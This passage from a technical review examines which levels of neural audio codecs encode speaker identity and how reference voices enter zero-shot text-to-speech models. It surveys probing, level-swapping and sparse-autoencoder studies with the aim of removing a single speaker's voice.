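A codec-token generator can only produce a voice by choosing codec tokens, so the codec's levels are an obvious place to look for speaker information. There are two conflicting accounts of which levels encode it.

One account goes back to AudioLM, an audio generator that Google researchers published in 2023. As Lee, Feng and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics*, early levels capture coarse properties such as speaker identity and recording conditions, and later levels add fine acoustic detail. This is plausible because the first level of RVQ captures as much of each frame as it can, and one person's "ah" differs a good deal from another's.

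The other account comes from SpeechTokenizer, a 2024 codec. Its developers trained level 1 to match HuBERT, a self-supervised speech model, so that it would hold the phonetic content and the later levels would supply timbre and prosody. Several newer codecs follow this design. On the SpeechTokenizer account, someone trying to edit out a voice would change only the later levels, whereas the AudioLM account implies starting at level 1.

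### Distilled levels and split quantizers

Distillation means training a network to reproduce the features of another network, the teacher. In a codec it adds a term to the training loss. In simplified form,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \lambda \sum_t \big(1 - \cos(A\,c^{(1)}_t,\ s_t)\big)$$

where $c^{(1)}_t$ is the level-1 entry for frame $t$, $s_t$ is the teacher's feature vector for the same moment, $A$ is a learned linear map and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. SpeechTokenizer's teacher is HuBERT, and Mimi, the codec of the spoken-dialogue system Moshi, has WavLM. A codec called PAST trains level 1 on phoneme labels instead.

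The added term rewards level 1 for matching the teacher but doesn't penalize speaker information. Level 1 loses that information only if phonetic content uses up its limited set of entries and the teacher's features contain little speaker information. Some teachers' features contain a lot of it. Aihara, Masuyama and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Disentangled Neural Speech Codecs from Self-Supervised Representations*, built a codec on the sixth layer of WavLM because earlier work had found that this layer correlates strongly with speaker identity.

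Plain RVQ chains its levels, so a later token only corrects the earlier ones. To see how this affects a voice, take a constructed example in which the first number in a frame's vector gives the vowel (0 for "ee", 4 for "ah") and the second gives the speaker (1 for Ana, −1 for Ben). The table shows the same four frames quantized with two level-1 codebooks. The content-only codebook has the entries (0, 0) and (4, 0), as ideal distillation would produce. The mixed codebook has (0, 1) and (4, −1).

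| Frame | Vector | Content-only codebook: level 1 + level 2 | Mixed codebook: level 1 + level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, "ee" | (0, 1) | (0, 0) + (0, 1) | (0, 1) + (0, 0) |
| Ana, "ah" | (4, 1) | (4, 0) + (0, 1) | (4, −1) + (0, 2) |
| Ben, "ee" | (0, −1) | (0, 0) + (0, −1) | (0, 1) + (0, −2) |
| Ben, "ah" | (4, −1) | (4, 0) + (0, −1) | (4, −1) + (0, 0) |

With the content-only codebook, Ana's level-2 entry is always (0, 1). Adding it to any of Ben's level-1 entries gives Ana's voice.

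With the mixed codebook, the level-2 entry (0, 0) belongs to Ana in "ee" and to Ben in "ah". A probe that reads only level 2 can identify the speaker in 75% of these frames, one that reads only level 1 is at chance, and one that reads both is always right. Exchanging levels can also produce a sum that matches no speaker's voice. For example, Ben's level-1 entry for "ee" plus Ana's level-2 entry from "ah" gives (0, 1) + (0, 2) = (0, 3).

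Mimi doesn't chain its distilled level to the rest. Vigneaux and Cole (2026), in *Probing neural audio codecs for distinctions among English nuclear tunes*, describe two quantizers that work in parallel. One codebook quantizes the encoder's vector $z$ to give level 1, and an RVQ stack starts afresh from the same vector to give the other levels. The input to level 2 is therefore

$$r^{(2)} = z - c^{(1)} \ \ \text{(chained)}, \qquad r^{(2)} = z \ \ \text{(split)}$$

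From level 3 on, both Mimi and SpeechTokenizer quantize what the previous level left over. According to *Steering Intonational Tunes in Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (Vigneaux and Cole, 2026), Mimi's split means that its later levels are not limited to encoding what level 1 misses. Level 2 of Mimi is therefore a rough description of the whole sound, including words and voice, while level 2 of SpeechTokenizer is a correction to level 1. A finding about "level 2" in one codec may not hold in the other.

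### How many levels each trait needs

Lee and colleagues tested 17 codecs with between 4 and 32 levels. They encoded recordings with all the levels, decoded them from only the first $k$, and checked whether the results preserved seven traits: sex, age group, accent, voice quality, emotion, speech flow (fluent speech and several kinds of disfluency) and non-verbal sounds such as laughter and coughing. They used pretrained classifiers, which they call machine listeners, to label each trait in the original and in every partial reconstruction.

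Their measure of agreement between the two judgments is Cohen's kappa, which discounts matches that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the share of clips on which the judgments match, and $p_e$ is the share expected to match by chance. If the classifier calls half the clips female in both versions, $p_e$ is 0.5, so matching judgments on 80% of all clips give $\kappa = (0.8 - 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6$. Lee and colleagues also weighted the clips so that every trait had the same mix of correct and incorrect judgments and of common and rare classes. Without this weighting, a trait could look well preserved just because its classifier is better.

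Trait depth is the point in the stack where kappa first reaches 90% of its value with all $K$ levels:

$$d = \min\left\{ \frac{k-1}{K-1} : \kappa(k) \ge 0.9\,\kappa(K) \right\}$$

A depth of 0 means level 1 is enough, and a depth of 1 means the trait requires all the levels. The kappas below are invented values for one trait in two eight-level codecs.

| Levels decoded | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 90% of final kappa | Trait depth |
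|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codec A | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 |
| Codec B | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 |

Codec B has the shallower depth, although codec A preserves the trait better at every level. Depth is measured relative to each codec's own ceiling, so a shallow depth can also mean that the later levels add little.

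Sex had the shallowest average depth across the 17 codecs, followed by speech flow. Voice quality and age group had the deepest, with emotion, accent and non-verbal sounds in between. Depth also varied within traits. For voice quality, the classifier's judgments of "deep" and "shrill" settled early, while textures such as husky, raspy and guttural needed an intermediate number of levels. For accent, judgments of common varieties of English settled earlier than those of Irish or South African English, which Lee and colleagues suspect reflects the codecs' training data.

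This gives the AudioLM account some support, since a large difference between voices appears at earlier levels than subtler ones. But timbre is spread across levels. Pitch alone often reveals a speaker's sex, and Lee and colleagues point out that a partial reconstruction might keep the pitch, lose the timbre and still be labelled as the same sex. The later traits, especially voice quality, are closer to what distinguishes one woman's voice from another's.

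The comparison between distilled and ordinary codecs is less clear. On average, level 1 of the distilled codecs preserved more of most traits, which is the opposite of what the SpeechTokenizer account predicts. Yet these codecs also had greater trait depths overall. The depth formula may explain part of the second result, because it assigns the same level a greater depth in a shorter stack. Level 4 has a depth of 0.43 in an eight-level stack but 0.10 in a 32-level one, and the nine distilled codecs average 13 levels while the other eight average 20. Lee and colleagues advise caution because the two groups differ in many other ways. Where they could compare two versions of one codec, a higher frame rate generally moved traits to earlier levels.

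None of the seven traits is individual identity. Two sisters of similar age, accent and voice quality could get the same labels at every depth, even though a verifier or someone who knows them could easily tell them apart. The labels also come from classifiers, which may respond to the poor sound of a partial reconstruction instead of the trait. Lee and colleagues compared the classifiers for five of the traits with alternative classifiers, and the kappas ranked codecs and depths in much the same order (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.98). The results are therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one classifier, but all the classifiers could share a weakness that human listeners don't have.

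### Individual speakers in SpeechTokenizer and Mimi

Sadok, Hauret and Bavu (2025), in *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs*, looked at individual speakers. They used SpeechTokenizer to encode 720 utterances by 24 speakers from LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobook readings. At each level, they averaged the codebook entries over each utterance to get one vector per recording. They then plotted these vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar vectors close together, and colored the points by speaker.

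The speakers hardly separated at level 1, formed distinct clusters at level 4, and formed more diffuse clusters at level 8. Speakers who were neighbors at one level tended to be neighbors at the others, so the levels seem to reflect some of the same similarities between voices.

To put numbers on this, Sadok and colleagues estimated the mutual information between each level and the speaker, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Their method, CLUB, estimates an upper bound:

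$$I(X;Y) \le \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}\big[\log p(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\mathbb{E}_{p(y)}\big[\log p(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the codec representation and $y$ is the speaker. The right-hand side is large when matching pairs of recording and speaker are much more probable than shuffled pairs. The estimates for identity, phonetic content and pitch each peaked at the level where the plots showed the clearest structure. Because CLUB estimates an upper bound, a level may hold less information than its estimate, but the agreement with the plots makes the ordering of levels more credible.

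This is good evidence for the SpeechTokenizer account in that codec, for two senses of "encoded". Identity can be read from level 4, and the geometry there groups recordings by speaker. It is weaker evidence about timbre. LibriSpeech's volunteer readers recorded themselves, so a cluster may partly reflect a microphone or a room. t-SNE distorts distances, so a loose cluster on the plot may be tighter in the original space. Averaging over time also discards rhythm.

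Level 4 also carries some information about the words. Sadok and colleagues counted which HuBERT tokens occurred with each codec token. SpeechTokenizer's level 1 matched the HuBERT tokens most closely, as it was trained to do, but every later level still showed a good association with them. Mimi's later levels also retained considerable phonetic content. Sadok and colleagues conclude that content, pitch and identity are entangled even in codecs designed to separate them.

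Speaker information is distributed differently across the levels of Mimi's split quantizer, at least for gender. In *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?*, Ballier, Saloev and colleagues (2026) encoded the TIMIT corpus, in which 630 Americans read short sentences, and counted the tokens that occurred only in men's speech or only in women's.

| Mimi level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
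|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct tokens | 1,821 | 858 | 1,641 | 1,857 | 1,919 | 1,916 | 1,933 | 1,943 |
| Exclusive to one gender | 9.1% | 30.9% | 22.1% | 9.5% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

Rare tokens can be exclusive by chance, so these percentages need a baseline with shuffled labels. Chance is a less likely explanation at level 2, because that level has the fewest distinct tokens and each one therefore appears more often on average.

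Both accounts may therefore hold for Mimi, at different levels. The distilled level 1 tends toward content, and the acoustic stack that starts at level 2 gives the coarse features of a voice first. Gender is only one such feature, and it is easy to detect. In *Probing the phon\*, representations of the Mimi codebooks*, Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet (2026) suggest, without testing it, that level 1 may also hold speaker detail because each Mimi token covers 80 milliseconds, longer than in codecs with higher frame rates.

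### Exchanging, cutting and overwriting levels

Speaker clusters at a codec level show only that identity can be read from that level. SpeechTokenizer manipulates the levels directly, combining level 1 of one utterance with levels 2 to 8 of another to transfer the second speaker's voice to the first speaker's words.

To the extent that swapping in levels 2 to 8 from a second recording transfers its speaker's voice, those levels together are enough to set the voice, even when level 1 comes from another speaker. The swap doesn't show which of the seven levels matter, or rule out speaker information in level 1, because seven levels from one speaker could outweigh one from the other. It also brings over some phonetic content from the second recording, which could affect the words.

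Swapping single levels between speakers could narrow this down, but the results could be hard to interpret. In the constructed example, a level-4 token from Ben corrects the sum of Ben's first three entries. If the token is added to Ana's first three entries instead, it may correct an error that isn't there, so a worse SIM score could come from this mismatch rather than from a loss of identity.

Vigneaux and Cole ran the most detailed exchange experiments, though they were studying intonation. They used the speech generators CSM, which uses Mimi with 32 levels, and Fish S2, which has a chained ten-level codec. Each generator spoke the same sentences in ten voices, once as a statement and once as a question. They then exchanged chosen levels between a matching statement and question over the final word, and measured how far the pitch contour moved toward the other version, from 0 (no change)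 to 1 (all the way).

| Levels exchanged | CSM (Mimi, split) | Fish S2 (chained) |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Level 2 only | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| All levels except 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

In CSM, exchanging levels 2 to 4 moved the contour about three quarters of the way, and exchanging levels 2 to 8 moved it as far as exchanging all 31. In Fish S2, exchanging level 1 also raised WER from 13% to 23%, although both recordings contained the same words. Vigneaux and Cole think this happened because the later levels were corrections to the old level-1 entries and no longer fit the new ones. The same exchange barely changed WER in CSM, where the other levels do not depend on level 1.

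In Mimi, levels were also exchanged between two different sentences in the same voice. After an exchange of level 1, a speech recognizer still transcribed the original final word in 97% of recordings and never the other sentence's word. After an exchange of levels 2 to 32, it transcribed the other sentence's word in 77% and the original in none. Level 1, the distilled level that developers often call "semantic", thus had almost no effect on which word the decoder produced. Spectrograms showed the same pattern. Exchanging level 1 between statement and question changed the final word by 1.7 decibels on average, compared with 11.3 for the other levels.

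Each of these exchanges used only one voice, so they can't show which levels encode speaker identity, but they make it doubtful that SpeechTokenizer's voice conversion method would work in Mimi. Taking levels 2 to 32 from another speaker's recording would probably transfer that speaker's voice, but it would also transfer the words in that recording, leaving little of the original utterance.

Truncation, which decodes only the first few levels, is simpler than an exchange but less informative. From level 1 alone, Mimi's decoder produced unvoiced, unintelligible sound. The contrast between statement and question appeared with two levels and was complete with three, but the words became intelligible over the same range, so truncation couldn't separate intonation from words. The same problem affects trait depth. If most properties of speech return together as the sound improves, the level at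 which a trait becomes recognizable may reflect sound quality more than where the codec encodes the trait.

An even cruder method is to overwrite a level's tokens. Ballier and colleagues replaced Mimi's level-1 tokens with arbitrary ones and found in informal listening that the result sounded very similar to the original. If so, the other seven levels are enough to carry the voice, as expected from Mimi's split design. Saloev and colleagues replaced all the level-1 tokens with a single constant token and measured word error rate instead of similarity. On eight sentences by one speaker, it rose from 49% for an ordinary Mimi reconstruction to 70%.

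That result fits poorly with the small effect of level 1 in CSM, but the conditions differ. CSM has 31 other levels to define the sound, rather than seven, and Vigneaux and Cole inserted tokens from real speech. Holding a constant token for a whole sentence gives the decoder an input unlike anything in its training. The recognizer also performed poorly on the unmodified reconstructions, and the test used only eight sentences.

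Saloev and colleagues' other evidence for phonetic content in Mimi's later levels calls for similar caution. They measured the share of uncertainty about the phoneme that a token removes, and found 0.84 at level 1 and between 0.56 and 0.67 at levels 2 to 8. To estimate the chance value, they shuffled the tokens at level 1, which gave 0.22 and 0.29 for the two sentences. But one of those sentences supplied only 2,436 tokens (58 speakers × 42 frames). At a level with over a thousand distinct tokens, many occur just once or twice, and a token that occurs once predicts its phoneme perfectly. The chance value may therefore be much higher at the later levels than at level 1. The exchange between sentences is stronger evidence, because the later levels changed the word itself.

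### One codebook, or a separate code for the speaker

BigCodec produces tokens at a high rate and has a single large codebook, rather than the early and late levels of an RVQ stack. Sadok and colleagues found that speakers still formed clusters in BigCodec, with some recordings outside them. A codec can therefore represent identity without a dedicated level, in the same tokens that represent the words. Changing the voice in such a codec would require finding the part of each codebook entry that encodes the voice, because there is no separate codebook to swap.

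They also trained a transformer, AnCoGen, to translate between codec tokens and separate descriptions of content, pitch, loudness and speaker. To convert a voice, they replaced the speaker description and generated new tokens for all levels. On ten speakers, the converted speech reached a cosine similarity to the target voice of 0.74 with SpeechTokenizer and 0.68 with BigCodec. Both codecs can therefore express the target voice, and a trained model can find suitable tokens. Because AnCoGen rewrote all the tokens, the result doesn't show which ones held the original voice.

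The opposite design gives the speaker a code of its own. Aihara and colleagues start from WavLM's features for the whole utterance, $W$, and replace each frame with the nearest of 1,000 fixed cluster centers, $C$, which mostly reflect phonetic content. From the remainder they compute

$$R = W - C, \qquad S = [\mu(R);\ \sigma(R)], \qquad P = \frac{R - \mu(R)}{\sigma(R)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over time. $S$ doesn't change during the utterance, so it serves as the speaker vector. $P$ does change and stands for prosody. The system quantizes both before the decoder recombines them with the content.

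Replacing the quantized $S$ with one from another person's utterance converted the voice and preserved the words, with a word error rate of 2.6%, compared with 1.9% for real speech. The conversion was good but incomplete, since a speaker verifier had an equal error rate of 5.6% on the converted speech and 1.1% on genuine recordings.

The size of the speaker code strongly affected the error rate. The best version used 1,280 bits per utterance. The error rate rose to 9.7% with 640 bits and 12.1% with 160 bits, but a larger code of 2,560 bits was also worse than the best version, at 7.5%. A few hundred bits seem too few to specify a voice well, even when the code represents only the speaker.

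This codec comes closest to meeting premise 1, that speaker identity is concentrated at one site, and premise 2, that the model uses it there. Its designers created that site deliberately. Codecs that chain or split ordinary RVQ levels were not built to keep speaker identity in one place, and the evidence suggests that they don't.

### Sparse autoencoders on codec representations

Instead of single levels, an edit can target the summed entries that reach the decoder. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, did this in five codecs, including Mimi, SpeechTokenizer and the Qwen3-TTS tokenizer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a vector as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. For a summed vector $\hat e$, theirs computes

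$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\hat e - b)\big), \qquad \tilde e = W_{\text{dec}} f + b$$

where TopK keeps the largest activations and sets the others to zero. For Mimi, whose vectors have 512 dimensions, the dictionary has 5,120 features and 52 are active in each frame.

The researchers next looked for features that were more active in one group of speakers than in another. Let $r_i^{(g)}$ be the average number of frames per recording in which feature $i$ is active for group $g$. The score for two groups is

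$$s_i = \frac{r_i^{(1)} - r_i^{(2)}}{r_i^{(1)} + r_i^{(2)} + \lambda\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the median of the summed frequencies and $\lambda = 100$. With so large a constant, the denominator is nearly the same for most features, and the ranking largely follows the plain difference in frequency. Wang and colleagues chose 30 features for each group. To turn a woman's recording into a man's, they set the active "female" features to $-\alpha$ and the active "male" ones to $+\alpha$, leaving inactive features alone, and decoded the result.

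Steering worked best on gender. In all five codecs, a classifier's probability that a female speaker was female fell sharply even at $\alpha = 0$, which switches the selected features off, and approached zero as $\alpha$ grew. When male speakers were steered toward female, that probability came close to 1 at $\alpha = 20$ in Mimi, SpeechTokenizer and the Qwen3-TTS tokenizer, but the effect was weaker in two older codecs, DAC and EnCodec. Steering made older speakers sound younger in every codec, but it was inconsistent at making younger speakers sound older, and in EnCodec the score for sounding older never rose above its starting value. Accents shifted in most cases, though a larger $\alpha$ sometimes undid part of the shift.

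Steering 30 random features in Mimi shifted the traits less than steering the selected ones, and barely shifted gender at all, so the selected features are related to the traits. But steering also generally raised WER and lowered predicted sound quality, often most where the trait shifted most, so the features evidently affect more than the voice. Wang and colleagues also selected the features on the same test recordings that they steered, so it is unclear how well a fixed set of features would work on new speakers.

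The experiment has two limitations that matter more for removing one person's voice. First, its features separate broad groups, such as women from men or people under 30 from people over 60, rather than single out one speaker. Second, it can't show which level encodes a trait. The decoder receives the sum of the entries, so the same change at level 2 or level 7 gives it the same input.

### What an edit to particular levels could remove

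Dropping or coarsening the later levels would blur the voices of Ana and everyone else, including the retain speakers. Judging by trait depth, finer voice quality and cues to age would degrade first, and Ana's sex would stay obvious the longest. An operator might accept this blurring in a tool that anonymizes all its speakers, and Lee and colleagues suggest using trait depths to decide which levels such a tool should regenerate.

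Few tokens, if any, are unique to Ana, so banning tokens is less selective than it looks. Even at Mimi's level 2, which has unusually many gender-exclusive tokens, men and women in TIMIT shared 69% of the tokens in use. Ana's speech is more likely to differ from other speakers' in which tokens it combines, across levels and over time, and how often. Most codec entries also have near neighbors, so a generator that loses one token can use a similar one.

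In a codec like SpeechTokenizer, replacing levels 2 to 8 with another speaker's could change Ana's timbre without much harm to her words. A system would first have to detect that it was about to produce her voice. Her timing would largely survive the swap because the level 1 frames stay in order, and parts of her accent might survive too. In Mimi, the same swap would probably replace the sentence as well. In a codec with a separate speaker code, the operator could swap that code and leave the other two streams alone, which is the cleanest of these options. However, speakers who sound like Ana would have similar codes, and the detection step would have to tell them apart.

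All of these edits act on sound the generator has already chosen. Like a zero-shot generator, a codec may hold no stored copy of Ana's voice to delete, because it builds unfamiliar voices from codebook entries that many speakers share. The decoders for Mimi, EnCodec and SpeechTokenizer are public, so anyone who obtains a generator's unedited tokens can decode them with an unmodified copy and hear her voice again.

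## The paths by which the reference voice enters the model

A zero-shot generator takes a speaker's voice from a reference recording each time it generates speech. Some systems feed the recording to the network as a sequence, others compress it into one vector, and many do both at several points. Every route also carries information besides the voice, such as background noise or the words spoken in the clip.

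### Reference tokens in the context

Like VALL-E, CosyVoice 2's language model generates speech by continuing the reference tokens. Its input consists of the reference transcript, the new text, a marker and the reference tokens, in that order. According to *CosyVoice 2*, the model uses these tokens to imitate accent, prosody, emotion and style. This route needs a transcript of the reference, and a long reference takes up context that the model could use for new speech.

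*MiniMax-Speech* (2025), a report on a hybrid generator from the company MiniMax, covers the effect of adding reference tokens. The system always gives its backbone a speaker vector, and users can add the reference tokens with their transcript. On a standard test set, adding them raised SIM from 0.783 to 0.799 in Chinese and from 0.692 to 0.738 in English, but also raised WER from 0.83% to 0.99% in Chinese and from 1.65% to 1.90% in English. The increase in WER was larger when Chinese speakers' voices read other languages. SIM and WER both rose in all seven languages, with WER in Czech going from 2.8% to 5.1%.

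Listeners found the speech made from the vector alone more natural. According to the report, this is because the backbone can then generate prosody that suits the new text instead of following the clip's. Some of the extra similarity may come from copied recording conditions, which affect SIM, rather than from timbre.

### One vector at the start of the sequence

*ZONOS2 Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a codec-token generator that receives the reference voice only as a vector. A speaker encoder taken from Qwen3-TTS turns a clip of any length into 2,048 numbers. After two linear maps, the vector occupies a single position at the start of the backbone's input. The system needs no transcript, and a longer clip takes up no extra context.

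A vector this large carries information besides the voice. Clark and colleagues list the clip's duration, its background noise and recording conditions, the exact words, and the positions of the pauses. This can be consistent with Carbonneau and colleagues' finding that verification embeddings fail to predict speech rate or the lengths of voiced stretches, because they tested other embeddings and used linear regression, which misses information that a large network can exploit.

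The extra information harms training, when the embedding comes from the same utterance the model has to predict. The model can lower its loss by extracting words and pauses from the embedding instead of learning to use the text. At generation, the clip contains different words, so this shortcut doesn't help. Clark and colleagues found that the model overfitted in this way before it learned to clone voices well.

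Their first remedy was linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which uses clips labelled by speaker to find directions that separate speakers. For a direction $w$ in the embedding space, LDA looks at the ratio

$$J(w) = \frac{w^\top S_B\, w}{w^\top S_W\, w}$$

where $S_B$ is the covariance of the speakers' average embeddings and $S_W$ is the covariance of clips around their own speaker's average. Suppose that along one direction the speakers' averages have a variance of 4 and clips by one speaker a variance of 1, while along another direction the two figures are 1 and 9. The ratio is 4 for the first direction and 0.11 for the second, so LDA prefers the first. Principal component analysis, which looks only at total variance, would prefer the second (10 against 5), although most of that variance has nothing to do with who is speaking.

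ZONOS2's LDA projection keeps 1,024 of 2,048 directions. LDA can find at most one fewer useful direction than there are speakers, so fitting the projection requires labelled clips from more than 1,024 people.

LDA can weaken only what varies between recordings of the same speaker. If Ana always records in the same room with the same microphone, LDA can't separate their effects from her voice. An edit that removes her direction from the embedding could then depend on that room and microphone, and fail when she records somewhere else.

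The projection delayed the overfitting but didn't end it, so Clark and colleagues changed the training as well. For 10,000 steps they computed the embedding from a random piece of the utterance and ignored the model's errors on that piece. For the last 10,000 steps they used the whole utterance and counted all errors, which they say keeps other speakers' voices out of the output. They also added noise, music, reverberation or compression to some clips before computing the embedding, but kept the target clean so the model would learn not to copy these effects.

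MiniMax-Speech trains its speaker encoder together with the backbone instead of using one from speaker verification. When the reference and the target were the same audio, here too words leaked through the vector and performance suffered, so training has to use different clips. *MiniMax-Speech* describes the vector as largely free of textual content, and the low error rates across languages support that. The encoder is also meant to capture prosodic style, so the vector carries more than timbre.

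### Adaptive normalization and the reference spectrogram

A vector can also enter at every block instead of once at the start. F5-TTS uses adaptive normalization to tell each block the flow time, and Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *DiFlow-TTS*, use it for the speaker as well. Their system generates codec tokens by a discrete form of flow matching, which starts with every token masked and fills them in over many steps. It adds two vectors of equal length,

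$$c_g = \mathrm{MLP}_1(s) + \mathrm{MLP}_2(t)$$

where $s$ is the speaker embedding, $t$ is the time step, and each MLP is a small feed-forward network. Every one of the 12 blocks computes its scales, shifts and gates from $c_g$. The speaker therefore influences every frame in every block without passing through attention.

DiFlow-TTS has two more routes. Its codec, FACodec, divides speech into one codebook for prosody, two for content and three for acoustic detail, plus a speaker embedding. The reference's prosody and acoustic tokens go into the network's context, and zeros replace its content tokens to keep the reference's words out. The speaker embedding enters a second time at the codec's decoder, which needs it to turn tokens into sound.

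F5-TTS takes in the reference as a spectrogram beside the part it has to fill, and this spectrogram contains everything audible in the clip, including hiss, echo and words. In *Guidance at Pure Noise Erodes Speaker Similarity in Few-Step Token-Conditioned Flow-Matching TTS*, Lee and Choi (2026) measured how far the model's prediction from pure noise moves when they erase its inputs. Erasing only the reference moved it 0.8 times as far as erasing both the reference and the text. They attribute this to the reference helping to determine the content in models like F5-TTS, which work from text without speech tokens.

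Before the network runs, F5-TTS uses Ana's tempo to estimate how long the new speech should be. If Ana talks fast, the output will be fast, no matter how the activations are edited.

Some systems mix all these methods. *PFluxTTS* (2026) combines the predictions of two decoders. One attends to 16 vectors that summarize the reference, and the other receives a single vector because a longer sequence made that decoder skip words. A separate vector, from a speaker-verification model, adjusts the text encoders through adaptive normalization. Training masks the part of the target that the reference was taken from, to keep the reference's words from leaking.

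### The double route in CosyVoice 2

In CosyVoice 2, the language model gets the reference tokens and transcript, and the flow model gets a speaker embedding, the reference spectrogram, and the reference tokens joined to the newly generated ones. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) describes the same inputs for CosyVoice 3. In *TTSonic* (2026), whose flow model starts from CosyVoice 3's weights, the embedding specifies the speaker's overall identity and the spectrogram supplies fine local detail.

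The first CosyVoice also gave the language model a speaker embedding. *CosyVoice 2* gives two reasons for removing it. One is to prevent "information leaking", which Clark and colleagues later described in more detail. The other is that a vector computed from a whole utterance also contains the language and manner of speaking, which made prosody less natural and voices harder to use in another language. Removing the embedding lowered the Chinese character error rate from 2.96% to 2.56% and English WER from 4.57% to 3.81%, with little change in SIM.

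The paper concludes that the language model mainly handles content and the flow model mainly restores speaker identity. Two tests of the tokens passed between them support this. The tokenizer's features had different distributions for three speakers before quantization and nearly indistinguishable ones afterward, and a speaker classifier trained on the quantized features failed to converge. Three speakers are very few, and a failed training run is weak evidence that information is absent, but the later finding that acoustic properties are harder to probe in CosyVoice 2's backbone is consistent with the paper's conclusion.

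Switching the flow model to streaming mode, in which it generates short chunks, raised SIM by 0.005 to 0.012 on all three test sets, while switching the language model to streaming changed it by at most 0.003. The paper suggests that early chunks benefit from a higher ratio of reference to new speech.

Lee and Choi found a larger difference when they reduced the flow model's steps from ten to two. SIM, multiplied by 100, fell by 5.8 points, while WER hardly changed. They argue that the tokens already determine the words and rhythm, so the flow model can only get the speaker wrong. In F5-TTS, which has no such tokens, WER rose instead.

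The flow model thus seems to supply most of the timbre, an anatomical cue, while behavioral cues such as accent and rhythm mostly pass through the tokens. SIM mainly measures anatomical cues, so a small change in SIM is weak evidence about what the language model contributes to a recognizable voice.

### Removing one route

Three of these papers compare systems with and without one route into the network.

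| System | Route removed | Other routes for the voice | SIM with it | SIM without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2, Chinese | embedding in the language model | reference tokens; all flow-model inputs | 0.808 | 0.804 |
| CosyVoice 2, English | same | same | 0.730 | 0.740 |
| DiFlow-TTS | embedding in the blocks | reference tokens; embedding at the codec decoder | 0.454 | 0.378 |
| MiniMax-Speech | learned vector in the backbone | reference tokens | 0.746 | 0.726 |
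| MiniMax-Speech | reference tokens in the backbone | learned vector | 0.746 | 0.730 |

The output kept the reference voice after each of these removals. In MiniMax-Speech, either route into the backbone alone gives nearly the same speaker similarity as both together. The flow model may partly explain this. It has its own speaker embedding in the full system, and if it kept that embedding during the comparison, it could have supplied much of the timbre in every version.

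The report's own figures cast doubt on its claim that a learned encoder improves similarity. Without reference tokens, a fixed embedding from a speaker-verification model scored 0.746 on similarity (SIM), and the learned encoder scored 0.730. The learned encoder gave fewer word errors (1.25% against 1.40%). SIM may favor the fixed embedding, since both come from networks trained to verify speakers.

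In DiFlow-TTS, removing the embedding from the blocks changed pitch more than overall similarity, raising the pitch error relative to the reference from 8.0 to 20.9. The remaining routes may supply much of the timbre while the embedding sets the pitch range, which would fit with mean pitch being one of the features that verification embeddings capture best. But a fall in SIM doesn't by itself identify a speaker route. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the content embedding, which comes from the text, SIM fell even further, to 0.333, and predicted sound quality also dropped sharply.

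Experiments like these usually retrain the model without the missing part, which lets the other routes compensate. Editing a finished model involves no retraining, so the immediate loss of similarity could be larger. But anyone who can fine-tune the edited model could then train the remaining routes to compensate.

### Giving two routes different speakers

Sending different speakers' voices through two routes shows which route has more control over the output voice. Lee and colleagues, who developed FC-TTS, tested FACodec this way. They gave its decoder codec tokens from acted emotional speech in the RAVDESS corpus, along with another person's speaker embedding. The output's similarity to that person was only 0.27, so the embedding did not fully control the voice.

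Some of the actor's timbre probably remained in the tokens, which is why Lee and colleagues consider FACodec's separation imperfect. But WER was also 8.4%, on a corpus with only two short sentences, so the decoder may instead have performed poorly on a combination that was absent from its training data. Measuring the output's similarity to the actor would help distinguish these explanations, because only leftover timbre should raise it.

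FC-TTS tries to separate timbre from style at the input. It uses only FACodec's speaker embedding and prosody tokens, and leaves out the content and acoustic tokens because they could carry unwanted information. Generation then has two stages:

1. A transformer takes the phonemes and the speaker embedding, which enters through adaptive normalization, and produces a blurred spectrogram with the right timbre.
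2. A flow-matching decoder sharpens this spectrogram, guided by a summary of the prosody tokens from the style reference. A small fixed number of vectors, rounded to discrete values, makes up the summary, so it has little room for the details of the original sound.

In training, both inputs usually come from the target utterance, but the system sometimes takes the speaker embedding from another part of the same long recording. An extra loss measures how well other networks can recover the speaker embedding and the prosody tokens from the generated spectrogram.

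In the same mismatched test, FC-TTS reached a similarity of 0.48 to the intended speaker. When listeners compared it with FACodec, they judged FC-TTS's timbre closer to that speaker's 66.1% of the time and FACodec's closer 10.7% of the time. In a separate test, FC-TTS took style from an expressive clip and timbre from a neutral clip by the same person, while F5-TTS received a single reference. Listeners preferred FC-TTS's prosody by 65.5% to 8.9%.

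The separation reduces similarity somewhat. In ordinary cloning from one reference, FC-TTS scores 0.60, compared with 0.67 for an F5-TTS of similar size that Lee and colleagues trained on the same corpus. FC-TTS had a lower word error rate, at 1.88% against 3.30%. Removing the two-stage design left the similarity score at 0.60, while removing the extra loss lowered it to 0.48 and more than tripled the word error rate. The extra loss thus appears to matter more for the voice than the two-stage design does.

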